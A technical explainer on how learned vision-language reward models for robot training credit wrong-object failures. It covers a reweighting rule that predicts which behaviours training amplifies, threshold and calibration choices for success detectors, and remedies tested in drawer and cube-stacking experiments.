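The table applies the rule to one of Luo and colleagues' two initial drawer policies. The shares and scores come from 512 episodes, except the score for other failures, which is calculated from the overall average of 0.32. The last column is calculated with 1/β = 2 and with each episode's score replaced by the mean score for its outcome.

| Outcome | Initial share | Mean Robometer score | Share at 1/β = 2 |
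|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | about 0.18 | 47% |

The weights are exp(1.28) = 3.6 for a success, exp(1.22) = 3.4 for a wrong-object failure and exp(0.36) = 1.4 for any other failure. The last column shows each initial share multiplied by its weight, then divided by the sum of those products. This calculation is an illustration, whereas Luo and colleagues' prediction uses the score of each episode.

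Success rises by about 13 points in this example, so a developer who tracked only the success rate would think training had gone well. Wrong-object failures also rise, by 9 points, because they and successes both replace low-scoring failures, such as closing the gripper on air. Successes score 0.03 higher than wrong-object failures, but this difference has little effect until the low-scoring failures have nearly disappeared. As 1/β increases further, wrong-object failures peak at about 37% of episodes when 1/β is near 9, and they fall below their initial 14% only when 1/β reaches about 54.

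Real scores also vary within each outcome, and under strong optimisation the highest scores have the most influence. Suppose every success scores 0.6, while half of the wrong-object failures score 0.9 and the other half 0.2. Successes have the higher mean, 0.60 against 0.55, so they gain more under weak optimisation. At 1/β = 10, however, the average weight is about 400 for successes and 4,000 for wrong-object failures. Shapira and colleagues also note that a few very high scores can reverse the direction of change as optimisation gets stronger.

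Luo and colleagues saw this reversal in a second set of experiments with a restricted policy. Training changed only how often the robot started from each of 24 fixed sequences of random noise and left its network unchanged. In two GRPO runs on the drawer task, Robometer's average score more than doubled while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4 out of 64. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. Matching runs on a ground-truth reward ended with 54 and 58 successes, so the restricted policy could do the task.

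### The same rule for a verdict

With a binary reward, the weight exp(r/β) is exp(1/β) for an accepted episode and 1 for a rejected one. If the detector accepts a share a_c of the episodes with outcome c, then

M_c = 1 + a_c · [exp(1/β) − 1]

With a binary detector, an outcome's mean reward is the rate at which the detector accepts it. An outcome becomes more common if its acceptance rate is above the average across all episodes, however strong the optimisation is.

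*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that, under the formula, the policy approaches the initial policy with all rejected episodes removed as optimisation gets stronger. Accepted episodes keep their odds relative to one another, so the policy's success rate approaches the detector's precision on the initial policy's episodes.

Robometer's success test, with its threshold of 0.6, accepted 73% of successes, 89% of wrong-object failures and 1.6% of other failures on 4,464 episodes from the restricted-policy experiments. Applying these rates to the drawer's initial shares in the table above leads to a policy with 48% successes, 48% wrong-object failures and 4% other failures. This too is an illustration, because the acceptance rates come from different episodes. The detector's Youden's J on the initial policy would be a respectable 0.57. Replacing a graded score with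 a verdict from the same model therefore may not remove the error.

With a binary verdict, wrong-object failures can grow at most 1.2 times as much as successes, which is the ratio of their acceptance rates (89/73). A graded score that ranks those failures highest can increase their advantage without limit. The cap holds only if the policy can adjust the probability of every episode separately. Dymetman trained a small sequence model that could not. The checker accepted 9 of the 27 possible sequences, and at 1/β = 10 the model put 97% of its probability on a single accepted sequence. If a robot could learn only one drawer-opening habit, Robometer's success test would favour the upper drawer, because it accepts that outcome more often.

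Robometer's own training recipe also favours opening the wrong drawer, because it applies a penalty at every step until this test fires. On average, the test fired at step 236 of 300 for wrong-object failures and at step 295 for successes, so opening the wrong drawer ended the penalties about 60 steps sooner.

### What the drawer policies learned

In the main experiments, Luo and colleagues trained diffusion policies, which produce a movement by refining random noise in steps. Training could change all 252 million of the refining network's parameters. Each reward model scored eight frames from every episode. Robometer's reward was its predicted probability of success at the last frame, and RoboReward-8B's was the average of the five possible grades, weighted by their probabilities. The ground-truth reward was the final opening of the middle drawer divided by 54 mm, capped at 1.

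They then tested every policy from the same 512 starting conditions. The table shows changes in percentage points for the policy that began with 17.2% successes and 14.1% wrong-object failures.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 8 | +10.0 | +10.2 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Ground truth | 8 | +14.5 | +1.9 |

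Wrong-object failures increased in all 14 runs that used learned rewards. They were 8.3 points more common under Robometer than under the ground-truth reward (95% interval 5.0 to 11.6). They also rose slightly under the ground-truth reward, but that rise could be due to chance.

The ground-truth reward in this experiment is also a graded progress score, giving 0.83 to a middle drawer that is 45 mm open, and it raised success the most. Partial credit therefore did not cause the wrong-object failures. The learned rewards made those failures more common by giving credit for moving the wrong drawer, and a binary success detector with the same error would do so too.

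The success rate also made Robometer look better than it was, because an episode counts as a success even if the robot opens both drawers. Only 4.8 points of Robometer's 10-point gain in success came from episodes in which the upper drawer stayed within 20 mm of its starting position. Under the ground-truth reward, successes of this kind rose by 10.8 points.

A second initial policy, already trained with learned rewards, began with 23.0% successes and 16.6% wrong-object failures. Robometer raised successes by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. A ground-truth reward given for each change in the drawer's opening raised successes by 13.3 points without increasing wrong-object failures.

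Luo and colleagues also compared each policy's behaviour from the same starting conditions before and after training. Across the five Robometer runs from the second policy, 302 other failures became successes and another 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and only 50 wrong-object failures became successes. This fits the rule, under which both high-scoring outcomes replace low-scoring failures.

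They also reweighted the 512 initial episodes by their individual scores, choosing β so that the average reward rose as much as it had in training. For Robometer and the first policy, this gave increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, compared with measured increases of 10.0 and 10.2. The calculation was less accurate for a small success classifier they trained as a control. It gave a 33-point rise in success from the second policy, but the measured rise was 16. Because β depends on the reward gain at the end of training, a developer can predict only the direction of these changes before training.

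### Why a good accuracy figure hid the problem

In the drawer task, Robometer was barely better than guessing at telling successes from wrong-object failures, with an AUROC of 0.539 on the first policy's episodes. It had seemed well suited to the task by the usual measure, AUROC across all failures, which was 0.850. This means it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time.

The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are:

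AUROC = λ · AUROC(success vs wrong-object) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(success vs other)

Here λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The policy failed 424 times and 72 of those failures involved the wrong drawer, so λ is 0.17. The AUROC was 0.539 against wrong-object failures and 0.914 against other failures, which gives an overall AUROC of 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

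Something close to that happened with the second policy. Over 20,992 episodes from this policy and the policies trained from it, Robometer's overall AUROC was 0.813, but it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen wrong-object failure only 37% of the time. Of the 16 highest-scoring episodes, 13 were wrong-object failures.

Luo and colleagues traced the error to the way the model uses the instruction. They rescored 3,584 recorded episodes with "open the top drawer" in place of "open the middle drawer". Episodes in which the robot had opened the middle drawer still averaged higher scores than those in which it had opened the top drawer (0.75 against 0.60). When the instruction was "pick up the cup", all scores fell to between 0.01 and 0.02. The scores therefore reflected whether the instruction was to open a drawer or pick up a cup, but did not correctly reflect which drawer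 it named. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake when the instruction named the top drawer.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues included videos paired with mismatched instructions in Robometer's training. Without these pairs, Kendall's τ for ranking failed, poor and successful attempts fell from 0.64 to 0.56. But in most of the pairs, the video probably differs from the instruction in more than the object, so the model can often reject the mismatch without checking which object the instruction names. Luo and colleagues recommend adding videos of the same action on another object in the same scene.

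This may also explain why Robometer made no false detections in the real-robot bowl experiment but accepted most wrong-drawer episodes here. A bowl usually looks different from the other things on a cluttered table, whereas the middle and upper drawers differ mainly in position. Visible differences don't always prevent such errors, though. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a case in which RoboReward-8B gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was told to put an onion in a pot but moved an egg instead.

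### Predicting the result for stacked cubes

In the stacking task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The initial policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it chose a cube mostly by position. So when the robot stacks the decoy, it does so instead of stacking the target. Luo and colleagues compared the mean scores of these two outcomes with each other, not with the average of all episodes.

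Robometer gave higher scores when the robot took a cube from the second of two positions. Position affected the score more than the difference between the cubes when the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, but colour mattered more when the decoy was blue. Luo and colleagues made a prediction for each of three arrangements before training three policies per arrangement on Robometer's score.

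| Arrangement | Mean score, decoy stacked | Mean score, target stacked | Predicted | Decoy stacked, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy | about 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions held. Training on the ground-truth reward eliminated decoy stacks in every arrangement. Training on Robometer eliminated them in two arrangements, where it raised success to 88% and 84%. Swapping the positions of two cubes could determine whether the same reward model ruined the policy or trained it well.

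Correct predictions depended on the choice of comparison. In the second arrangement, decoy stacks scored 0.52 and all episodes together averaged 0.34, so the comparison used for the drawer would have wrongly predicted an increase in decoy stacks. In the third, the policy made one choice of position for both decoys. Applying the rule to each decoy separately would have predicted a fall in the target's share of stacks with the near-red decoy, but it rose by 52 points. A developer therefore has to know which behaviours the policy can exchange for one another, and scores alone may not show this.

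The restricted-policy experiments were a broader test, covering both tasks, two reward models and two training algorithms. Across 26 combinations of training run and decoy, the rank correlation between the calculated and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. As with the drawer, the strength of optimisation used in the calculation came from the finished runs.

Luo and colleagues also tested two quantities that a developer can measure before training, using Robometer on the drawer task. The gap between the mean score of wrong-object failures and the overall mean score correlated at 0.80 with the later change in how common those failures were. The AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures correlated at only 0.10 with that change.

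### Trials on a real robot

Luo and colleagues then ran the drawer policies on a Franka Research 3 robot arm with a full-size copy of the simulated cabinet. They tested the initial policy 120 times. For each reward, they also tested three trained policies 40 times each, with no further training on the robot.

The initial policy succeeded in 10.8% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 8.3%. After training on Robometer, it succeeded in 17.5% and opened the wrong drawer in 24.2%. After training on the ground-truth reward, it succeeded in 20.0% and opened the wrong drawer in 10.0%. The wrong-drawer rate was 14.2 percentage points higher with Robometer than with the ground-truth reward, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25. The difference in success was too small to distinguish from chance, so a developer who counted only successes could not have told which reward led the robot to open the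 wrong drawer more often.

These trials show that the learned habit transfers from simulation to a real robot. They do not test training on real video, but Robometer made the same scoring error on the recordings. It gave the initial policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all of that policy's trials.

### A check before training

A developer can apply the rule to a candidate reward in four steps:

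1. Run the initial policy on a set of test episodes.
2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every episode with the candidate reward.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with that of the episodes they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

The check took 120 to 512 episodes in Luo and colleagues' experiments, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Without a simulator, a person can label the check's videos by hand because there are so few.

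The check was correct in all nine studies with fully trainable policies. It predicted an increase in five and no increase in four, and seven of the nine predictions were made before training. For example, RoboReward-8B gave wrong-object failures on the drawer task an average score of 0.95, compared with 0.79 for all episodes, so the check correctly predicted that these failures would increase. The evidence is weaker than nine correct predictions might suggest, because the studies cover only two tasks and several share an initial policy.

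Gentler training does not solve the problem that the check reveals. In the Robometer runs that started from the second drawer policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40. Success also rose steadily, so stopping early would have reduced both the benefit and the harm.

### Removing the credit for the wrong object

To address this, Luo and colleagues change the images the reward model receives. After an episode ends, the simulator re-renders each of the eight frames with every object the instruction does not name moved back to its initial position. The robot and the named object stay where they were in the original frame. Robometer then scores the new frames with the original instruction. If the instruction names the middle drawer and the robot opened only the upper one, the new frames show every drawer in its initial position,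 apart from any movement of the middle one.

On the first drawer policy's episodes, the mean score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The mean score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. The check now predicted no increase, and three training runs confirmed it. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as under the ground-truth reward. In the stacking arrangement where the robot had learned from Robometer's scores to stack the decoy, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the Franka, policies trained with re-rendered frames opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%.

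To check that the reset was responsible, Luo and colleagues also re-rendered the frames without moving anything back. The robot again learned to stack the decoy and open the wrong drawer.

Two simpler remedies failed. One subtracted the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the correct instruction. Because Robometer barely distinguishes the drawers, the difference ranked successes below wrong-object failures about four times out of five. The other gave no reward if any object not named in the instruction had moved by more than 1 mm. The initial policy had moved another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successes, so this rule removed nearly all the useful reward. Successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512.

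Shapira and colleagues derive another correction, which subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for every episode that shows the unwanted behaviour. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops the behaviour from becoming more common. In the drawer illustration with 1/β = 2, a penalty of about 0.30 would hold wrong-object failures at 14%. But the developer would need to identify every training episode that involves the wrong drawer, which is the judgement the reward model gets wrong. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training.

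Re-rendering needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore a past state and move objects within it, so a robot that learns from real camera images cannot use it. The success classifier that Luo and colleagues used as a control might work instead. They trained it on 384 labelled drawer episodes, including some from policies that had already learned to exploit earlier rewards. When they used its output as the reward, success rose by 15.8 points from the second initial policy and wrong-object failures did not increase. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score brought no further improvement. The labels came from the simulator, but a person could label the same number of episodes from video.

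The re-rendered reward also corrects only the credit given for moving unnamed objects. If the robot opens the middle drawer 45 mm and the model mistakes that for 54 mm, the new frames show the drawer in the same position, so they don't correct the error. On tasks where the robot has to move an unnamed obstacle out of the way, putting the obstacle back could make a real success look impossible. The check can only warn about failures that the developer thought to label, and it too can miss rare ones.

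## How thresholds and calibration change the outcome

If a reward model gives the right drawer and the wrong one the same scores, no threshold can separate them. Many models rank most successes above most failures, but a developer who wants a binary verdict still has to choose which scores count as a success. That choice affects how many failures earn a reward and how often the policy earns any reward.

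### Ranking and calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a detector outputs well-calibrated probabilities of success and a developer halves all of them. The order doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same. Calibration is now poor, because attempts with a score of 0.4 succeed 80% of the time. If the threshold stays at 0.5, no attempt can exceed it and the policy never earns a reward. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 restores the original verdicts.

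A graded reward has no threshold to move, but some changes of scale cancel when the algorithm uses group-normalised advantages. If every reward r in a group becomes ar + b, with a greater than 0, then the average and the standard deviation (SD) change in step with it:

[(ar + b) − (a·mean + b)] / (a·SD) = (r − mean) / SD

Adding a constant to the scores or multiplying them by a positive constant therefore doesn't change the advantages. Stretching some parts of the scale more than others does. The table shows a group with one success, one near miss and two clear failures.

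| Reward | Scores in the group | Success | Near miss | Each clear failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 | +1.36 | +0.15 | −0.75 |
| Half the score plus 0.1 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.2, 0.2 | +1.36 | +0.15 | −0.75 |
| Score squared | 0.81, 0.25, 0.04, 0.04 | +1.44 | −0.10 | −0.67 |
| Square root of the score | 0.95, 0.71, 0.45, 0.45 | +1.29 | +0.29 | −0.79 |

All four versions rank the attempts identically, so they have the same AUROC. But training on the original score makes the near miss more likely, while training on its square makes it less likely. The reweighting rule behaves similarly. Multiplying the scores by a constant only changes the strength of optimisation, but transforming them nonlinearly can move a failure's average score from above the overall average to below it.

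The cancellation does not hold if the policy earns a reward at every step, because adding a constant can then favor longer or shorter episodes, just as a step cost favors shorter ones. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges small differences. Eight failures that all score between 0.01 and 0.03 receive advantages as large as those in a group that ranges from 0 to 1, so the policy may learn from noise even though the score correctly puts every attempt near zero. A threshold avoids this because all eight attempts earn 0, so the group has no effect.

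Calibration helps in choosing a threshold because, if a detector's probabilities are accurate, accepting only attempts that score at least 0.8 gives an expected precision of at least 80%. This holds only if the policy succeeds about as often as the attempts used for calibration. Suppose half of those attempts were successes, but the policy succeeds in only 10% of its own. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 in favor of success. The policy has nine failures for every success, whereas the calibration recordings had one, so the true odds are 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. To accept only attempts with a true probability of at least 80%, the developer would need a threshold of about 0.97. Once the policy succeeds half the time, 0.8 is right again, provided that its successes and failures still look like those in the recordings.

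### Three thresholds for one detector

Suppose 10% of a policy's attempts succeed, 10% are near misses and 80% are clear failures. The acceptance rates in the first three rows are illustrative, and the other rows follow from them.

| | Loose | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 95% | 80% | 40% |
| Near misses accepted | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| Clear failures accepted | 5% | 1% | 0% |
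| All attempts accepted | 19.5% | 10.8% | 4.5% |
| Youden's J | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Precision | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Groups of eight with no reward | 18% | 40% | 69% |
| Groups of eight that reward only failures | 27% | 11% | 3% |

At the middle threshold, for example, an average of 10.8 out of 100 attempts earn a reward: 8 successes, 2 near misses and 0.8 clear failures. Precision is 8/10.8, or 74%, and the chance that none of eight attempts earns a reward is (1 − 0.108)⁸, or 40%.

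Youden's J is highest at the loose threshold and precision is highest at the strict one, but the middle threshold is arguably better than both for GRPO if the detector's errors are random. In groups of eight, the average advantage of a success exceeds that of a near miss by 0.7 at the loose threshold, 1.3 at the middle one and 0.8 at the strict one. It exceeds that of a clear failure by 1.8, 1.7 and 0.9. Training with the loose threshold therefore teaches the policy to avoid clear failures but only weakly reinforces successes over near misses. The strict threshold gives so few rewards that it separates successes from both kinds of failure less well than the middle one.

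Near misses tend to become more common as long as the detector accepts them more often than it accepts the average attempt. At the start, this is true for all three thresholds, though only barely for the strict one. Near misses start to decline once the share of the policy's attempts that earn a reward exceeds 20% at the middle threshold or 60% at the loose one.

Precision matters more if the detector's errors are repeatable, because the policy could learn to repeat a near miss that the loose threshold always accepts. If a stricter threshold rejects that near miss, it is worth using even though the policy learns more slowly at first.

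A strict threshold also wastes fewer groups as the policy improves. If 60% of attempts succeed, 30% are near misses and 10% are clear failures, only 9% of groups earn no reward at the strict threshold, compared with 69% at the start. At the loose threshold, all eight attempts now earn a reward in 11% of groups, and the policy learns nothing from those groups either. This favours raising the threshold during training.

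### A higher threshold for imagined attempts

A high threshold does little harm when attempts are easy to produce and the algorithm ignores the rejected ones. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a pretrained robot policy on five kinds of task, including stacking blocks, erasing a whiteboard and scooping nuts into a bowl. In each of two rounds, they recorded 50 real attempts per kind of task and used the recordings to improve a *world model*, here a video model that predicts what the cameras will show after a given action. The policy then made 500 imagined attempts per task inside the world model.

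A VLM with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the real attempts, classified the imagined ones as successes or failures. The policy learned to imitate the attempts the VLM accepted, along with the real successes. When the VLM gave only a yes-or-no answer, it accepted too many failures. The team checked its answers on 40 attempts they had labelled by hand.

| | VLM answers yes | VLM answers no |
|---|---|---|
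| Success | 15 | 7 |
| Failure | 8 | 10 |

The true positive rate was 68%, the false positive rate 44% and the precision 65%. At that precision, about a third of the accepted attempts would have been failures, and the policy would have learned to imitate them. Guo and colleagues therefore accepted an attempt only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8. They report that this significantly reduced false positives on the same 40 attempts. Raising the threshold could not recover any of the 7 missed successes, and it may have caused the detector to miss more.

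Missed successes do less harm here than in GRPO. When the detector rejects a successful attempt, that attempt gets zero weight in training rather than a negative advantage, so the policy loses only one example out of hundreds.

After two rounds, average success rose from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% for a policy that imitated only real successes. The experiment supports the method as a whole but does not isolate the effect of the threshold, because the team did not test the method with the plain yes-or-no filter. They tested it only with less imagined data and without real data.

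### A lower threshold for a detector that almost never fired

Wang, Yu and colleagues (May 2026) had the opposite problem in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*. They also trained policies inside a world model, using GRPO with groups of eight, and tested them on four sets of ten simulated tasks. One of the rewards they compared came from a small video classifier, not a VLM. For each set of tasks, they trained the classifier on ten demonstrations, one per task, using the final segments as examples of success and earlier segments or segments from other tasks as examples of failure.

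A threshold of 0.9 worked on those ten demonstrations, but almost nothing in the imagined attempts reached it, so the team lowered it to 0.5. The policies then received rewards but got worse. Average success fell from 43.4% to 31.7% with a world model that had seen none of the test tasks, and to 40.0% with one that had also trained on the ten demonstrations. When an off-the-shelf VLM, Qwen3-VL, judged the attempts instead, success rose to 49.4% and 54.5%, respectively.

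These results suggest that the classifier ranked attempts poorly, which a different threshold cannot correct. Wang, Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to the classifier overfitting to expert demonstrations, which made it misclassify the policy's less tidy attempts. The classifier also accepted an attempt if any segment of its video passed, which gave failed attempts many chances to earn a reward.

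For Qwen3-VL, the team used votes instead of a probability threshold. The model judged each video five times, with some randomness in its answers, and the attempt earned a reward if at least four answers were "Success". If each answer is "Success" with probability v, the chance of a reward is

5v⁴(1 − v) + v⁵

If each of five independent votes has probability v of being "success", the chance that at least four are "success" is 19% when v is 0.5, 74% when v is 0.8 and 92% when v is 0.9. The vote acts as a soft threshold and works even when the model's probabilities are unavailable. It helps when the model is uncertain, but if the model is confident in a wrong answer, all five votes will usually be wrong.

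A threshold that works on one set of tasks can fail on another. The team also tested Robometer with a threshold of 0.85 on about 10,000 simulator attempts per set. Its precision was 94% and its TPR 95% on tasks with new objects, but they fell to 28% and 9% on tasks with new goals. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues had used a threshold of 0.6 for the same model in their bowl experiment. It is therefore risky to copy a published threshold without checking it on labelled attempts at the new task.

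A stricter rule can discard doubtful attempts instead of treating them as failures. When Qwen3-VL accepted an imagined attempt, the team replayed its actions in the world model with different random noise and asked for a second verdict. If that verdict was "Failure", the attempt got an advantage of zero, so it had no direct effect on training. If the errors in the two videos were independent, this check would reduce an FPR of 20% to 4% and a TPR of 90% to 81%, without penalizing the successes it discarded.

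The check raised average success from 49.4% to 52.3% with the first world model and from 54.5% to 57.1% with the second. It mainly removes successes that the world model generated by chance, and it cannot catch a mistake that the VLM makes on both videos. A developer without a world model could do something similar by setting two thresholds and ignoring attempts that score between them.

### Changing the instruction instead of the threshold

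The wording of a prompt can also make a detector stricter or more lenient. When Wang, Yu and colleagues added detailed criteria for robot tasks to their prompt, Qwen3-VL became too strict and missed more successes. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, developed a method, Demo2Reward, that searches for wording that prevents false positives. Their detector is Qwen3-VL-8B, which receives five frames and an instruction and outputs 1 or 0. The method changes only the instruction:

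1. The developer collects three demonstrations in simulation, or ten on a real robot, and labels each frame by whether the task is done.
2. The program cuts a demonstration of T frames into T clips. All of them start at the first frame, and each is one frame longer than the last. A clip that ends before the task is done counts as a failure.
3. A second VLM receives the current instruction, a labelled demonstration, the detector's error rates and five examples that it misjudged. It then writes a new instruction.
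4. The program keeps the new instruction if it improves the detector's score on the clips, and repeats the process for 100 steps.

The score is

TNR + 0.01 · TPR

where TNR, the true negative rate, is 1 minus the FPR. A perfect detector scores 1.01. The formula puts so little weight on successes that a detector which always outputs 0 scores 1.00. A detector with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 2% scores only 0.99, so the search would prefer the useless detector. To beat the all-zero solution, an instruction must have an FPR below one hundredth of its TPR. Once the search finds an instruction that always leads to 0, it therefore rarely escapes. Gumbsch and colleagues reduce this risk by running the search ten times, with different starting points and two different VLMs as the writer, and keeping the best result.

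The table shows how the chosen instruction changed the detector's error rates on four simulated tasks.

| Task | TPR before | FPR before | TPR after | FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 100% | 26.1% | 68.8% | 0% |
| Put a round nut on a peg | 0.6% | 5.3% | 14.9% | 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 41.3% | 0% |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 33.3% | 1.4% | 6.7% | 0% |

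In the can task, the original instruction made the detector output 1 before the robot had finished. The new instruction required the can to sit stably in a compartment, with the gripper motionless and no longer touching it. Youden's J fell from 0.74 to 0.69 because the detector lost more true positives than false positives, but the policy learned much better with the new instruction. In the square nut task, J fell from 0.32 to 0.07, and the policy again improved.

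One reason may be that the clips are harder to judge than the training episodes. Many clips end just after the task is done, when the gripper may still be touching the object. In training, the detector judges only the complete episode, so it may recognise far more successes than the 6.7% in the table. Demonstrations also helped. One of the two training algorithms takes half of every batch from them, with correct rewards, so the policy can learn from successes even when the detector rarely outputs 1. GRPO has no such source of correct rewards.

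A low FPR can be misleading, as it was for the round nut. With the original instruction, the detector accepted only 5.3% of unfinished clips, but it accepted an even smaller share of finished ones, so J was slightly negative. When Gumbsch and colleagues trained a policy with this detector's output as the reward at every step, the policy earned more and more reward without ever completing the task.

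Demo2Reward increased success by up to 40% across four tasks in the MetaWorld simulator. On the stick task, the detector had accepted nothing with the original instruction, so any benefit there had to come from recognising more successes rather than from fewer false positives.

In one test, a real Franka arm had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 episodes, policies trained with the new instruction had a 20% higher success rate than those trained with the original one. They did about as well as policies trained on a ground-truth reward, which checked the position of the gripper rather than the lid. This result comes from three training runs on a single task.

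The FPR of 0% is weaker evidence than it seems because the method measured it on the same few demonstrations that it used to choose the instruction. Their unfinished clips show a competent robot on its way to success, with no dropped cans or wrong objects. Some instructions also rely on details of the scene, such as a green dot near a coffee machine. Another, for closing a box, requires the robot to lift the closed box off the table, which the task description does not mention. Policies trained with the box instruction still reached a similar success rate, but Gumbsch and colleagues warn that an instruction could stop working if the visual conditions change.

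### A threshold set on true successes

BiMI, the one-time binary reward that Huang and colleagues proposed for agents in games, sets its threshold from recordings of successes. The developer uses the VLM to score recordings that fulfil their instructions and chooses α, the share of successes they are willing to miss. The threshold is the score that a share 1 − α of the recordings reach. For example, with 99 recordings and an α of 10%, the threshold can be the tenth-lowest score. A new success from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of reaching the threshold, because its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99.

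This rule fixes the TPR at about 90% but doesn't limit the FPR, because it never uses the scores of failures. If failures all score lower than successes, the detector may accept none of them. If failures and successes have the same score distribution, it accepts about 90% of failures, and if failures score higher, it can accept more. In the three-threshold example above, an α of 5% gives the loose threshold, with a precision of 49%, and an α of 60% gives the strict one, with a precision of 89%.

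Huang and colleagues say that the rule minimises false positives, which is true only in the sense that, among thresholds that accept a given share of successes, the highest accepts the fewest failures. In their own tests, they joined two recordings and the two matching instructions, then swapped the order of the recordings or left one out, so that the steps were in the wrong order or one was missing. The VLM still gave these pairs high scores, so a threshold based only on true successes could accept many such failures.

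A developer who wants to limit false positives can apply the same reasoning to failures. With 99 failed attempts, a threshold at the 95th-lowest score gives a new failure of the same kind at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. This threshold does not guarantee any particular TPR, so the developer has to measure that separately. Even an FPR of 5% can be too high for a policy that rarely succeeds. The method also requires failed attempts, which demonstrations do not include.

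### When the policy moves away from the demonstrations

All these guarantees assume that new attempts resemble the recordings used to set the threshold. Training breaks that assumption, because its purpose is to change what the policy does.

The mix of failures changes first, as it did when wrong-drawer attempts came to make up most of the remaining failures. At the middle threshold in the example above, the FPR rises from 3.1% to 15% once 60% of attempts succeed, 30% are near misses and 10% are clear failures. Precision also rises, from 74% to 89%, because successes have become more common. A developer who tracked only precision would miss the growing share of failures that earn a reward.

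The policy can also reach states that the recordings do not cover. If the demonstrator always puts the can down carefully, the recordings have no example of a can leaning against the edge of its container, so a threshold chosen on them has not been tested on that case. If the detector gives such a can a high score, training makes the behaviour more common. A policy may also successfully open a drawer in a way that no demonstrator used but score too low to earn a reward, much as the imagined attempts fell short of the 0.9 threshold.

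A developer can detect these changes by labelling a sample of attempts during training. If 40 of 50 accepted attempts are real successes, the estimated precision is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Labelling some rejected attempts as well lets the developer estimate the TPR and FPR. Guo and colleagues had human labels for the real attempts in both rounds, but they fine-tuned their reward model only on those from the first. The success rate still rose from 74% to 87% in the second round, so the detector remained useful. A longer training run would give the policy more time to find failures that score above 0.8.

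## What robot experiments show when the two signals are compared

Four robotics teams have compared success detectors with progress scores by training policies on each. Two teams got better policies from progress scores and two from success detectors, but several of the experiments changed other things along with the signal.

### Three rewards from one model

Lee and colleagues' experiment changed the least between the reward models it compared. They used Robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks in which the simulator records both whether an episode succeeded and how much of the task the robot completed. They labelled episodes in three ways: 1 or 0 for success, a continuous progress value from 0 to 1, and the same progress sorted into five grades. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, on each kind of label to get three reward models.

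Each model supplied the reward on three tasks, with three training runs per task. The policy had already learned from demonstrations to turn random noise into movements. The training algorithm, DSRL, left the policy's network unchanged and learned which noise to feed it. The robot received a reward only at the end of each episode.

Policies trained on a progress score improved almost as fast as policies trained on the simulator's own reward, and it made little difference whether the score was continuous or had five grades. Policies trained on the learned success-or-failure verdict did clearly worse.

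The simulator's own reward in this comparison was also binary, so a correct yes-or-no reward was good enough for these tasks, and the problem was the learned detector's mistakes. Lee and colleagues conclude that a useful progress reward is easier to learn than a useful success reward. One likely reason is that errors in a progress reward do less harm. When a success is hard to recognize, a progress model might grade it 4 instead of 5, which still ranks it above most failures, while a detector might output 0. The comparison doesn't show whether false positives or false negatives caused the problem, or whether a different threshold would have helped.

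Lee and colleagues also tested whether more accurate reward models train better policies. They trained policies with versions of the five-grade model from several stages of its training, and with the VLM before any fine-tuning. The versions' accuracy on held-out episodes correlated with the success of the resulting policies at 0.83. This is good evidence that further training of a progress model is worthwhile, but weaker evidence for choosing between different models, because every version came from the same VLM and the same simulator. Lee and colleagues did not measure the correlation for verdicts.

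They then trained a real WidowX arm to put a toy monkey on a towel and to pull out a drawer. Each run lasted 6,000 steps, or at least 86 attempts. The table shows success in 20 test attempts per task.

| Reward | Signal | Monkey on towel | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 5% | 10% |
| Human | Verdict | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | Five grades | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Five grades | 10% | 45% |

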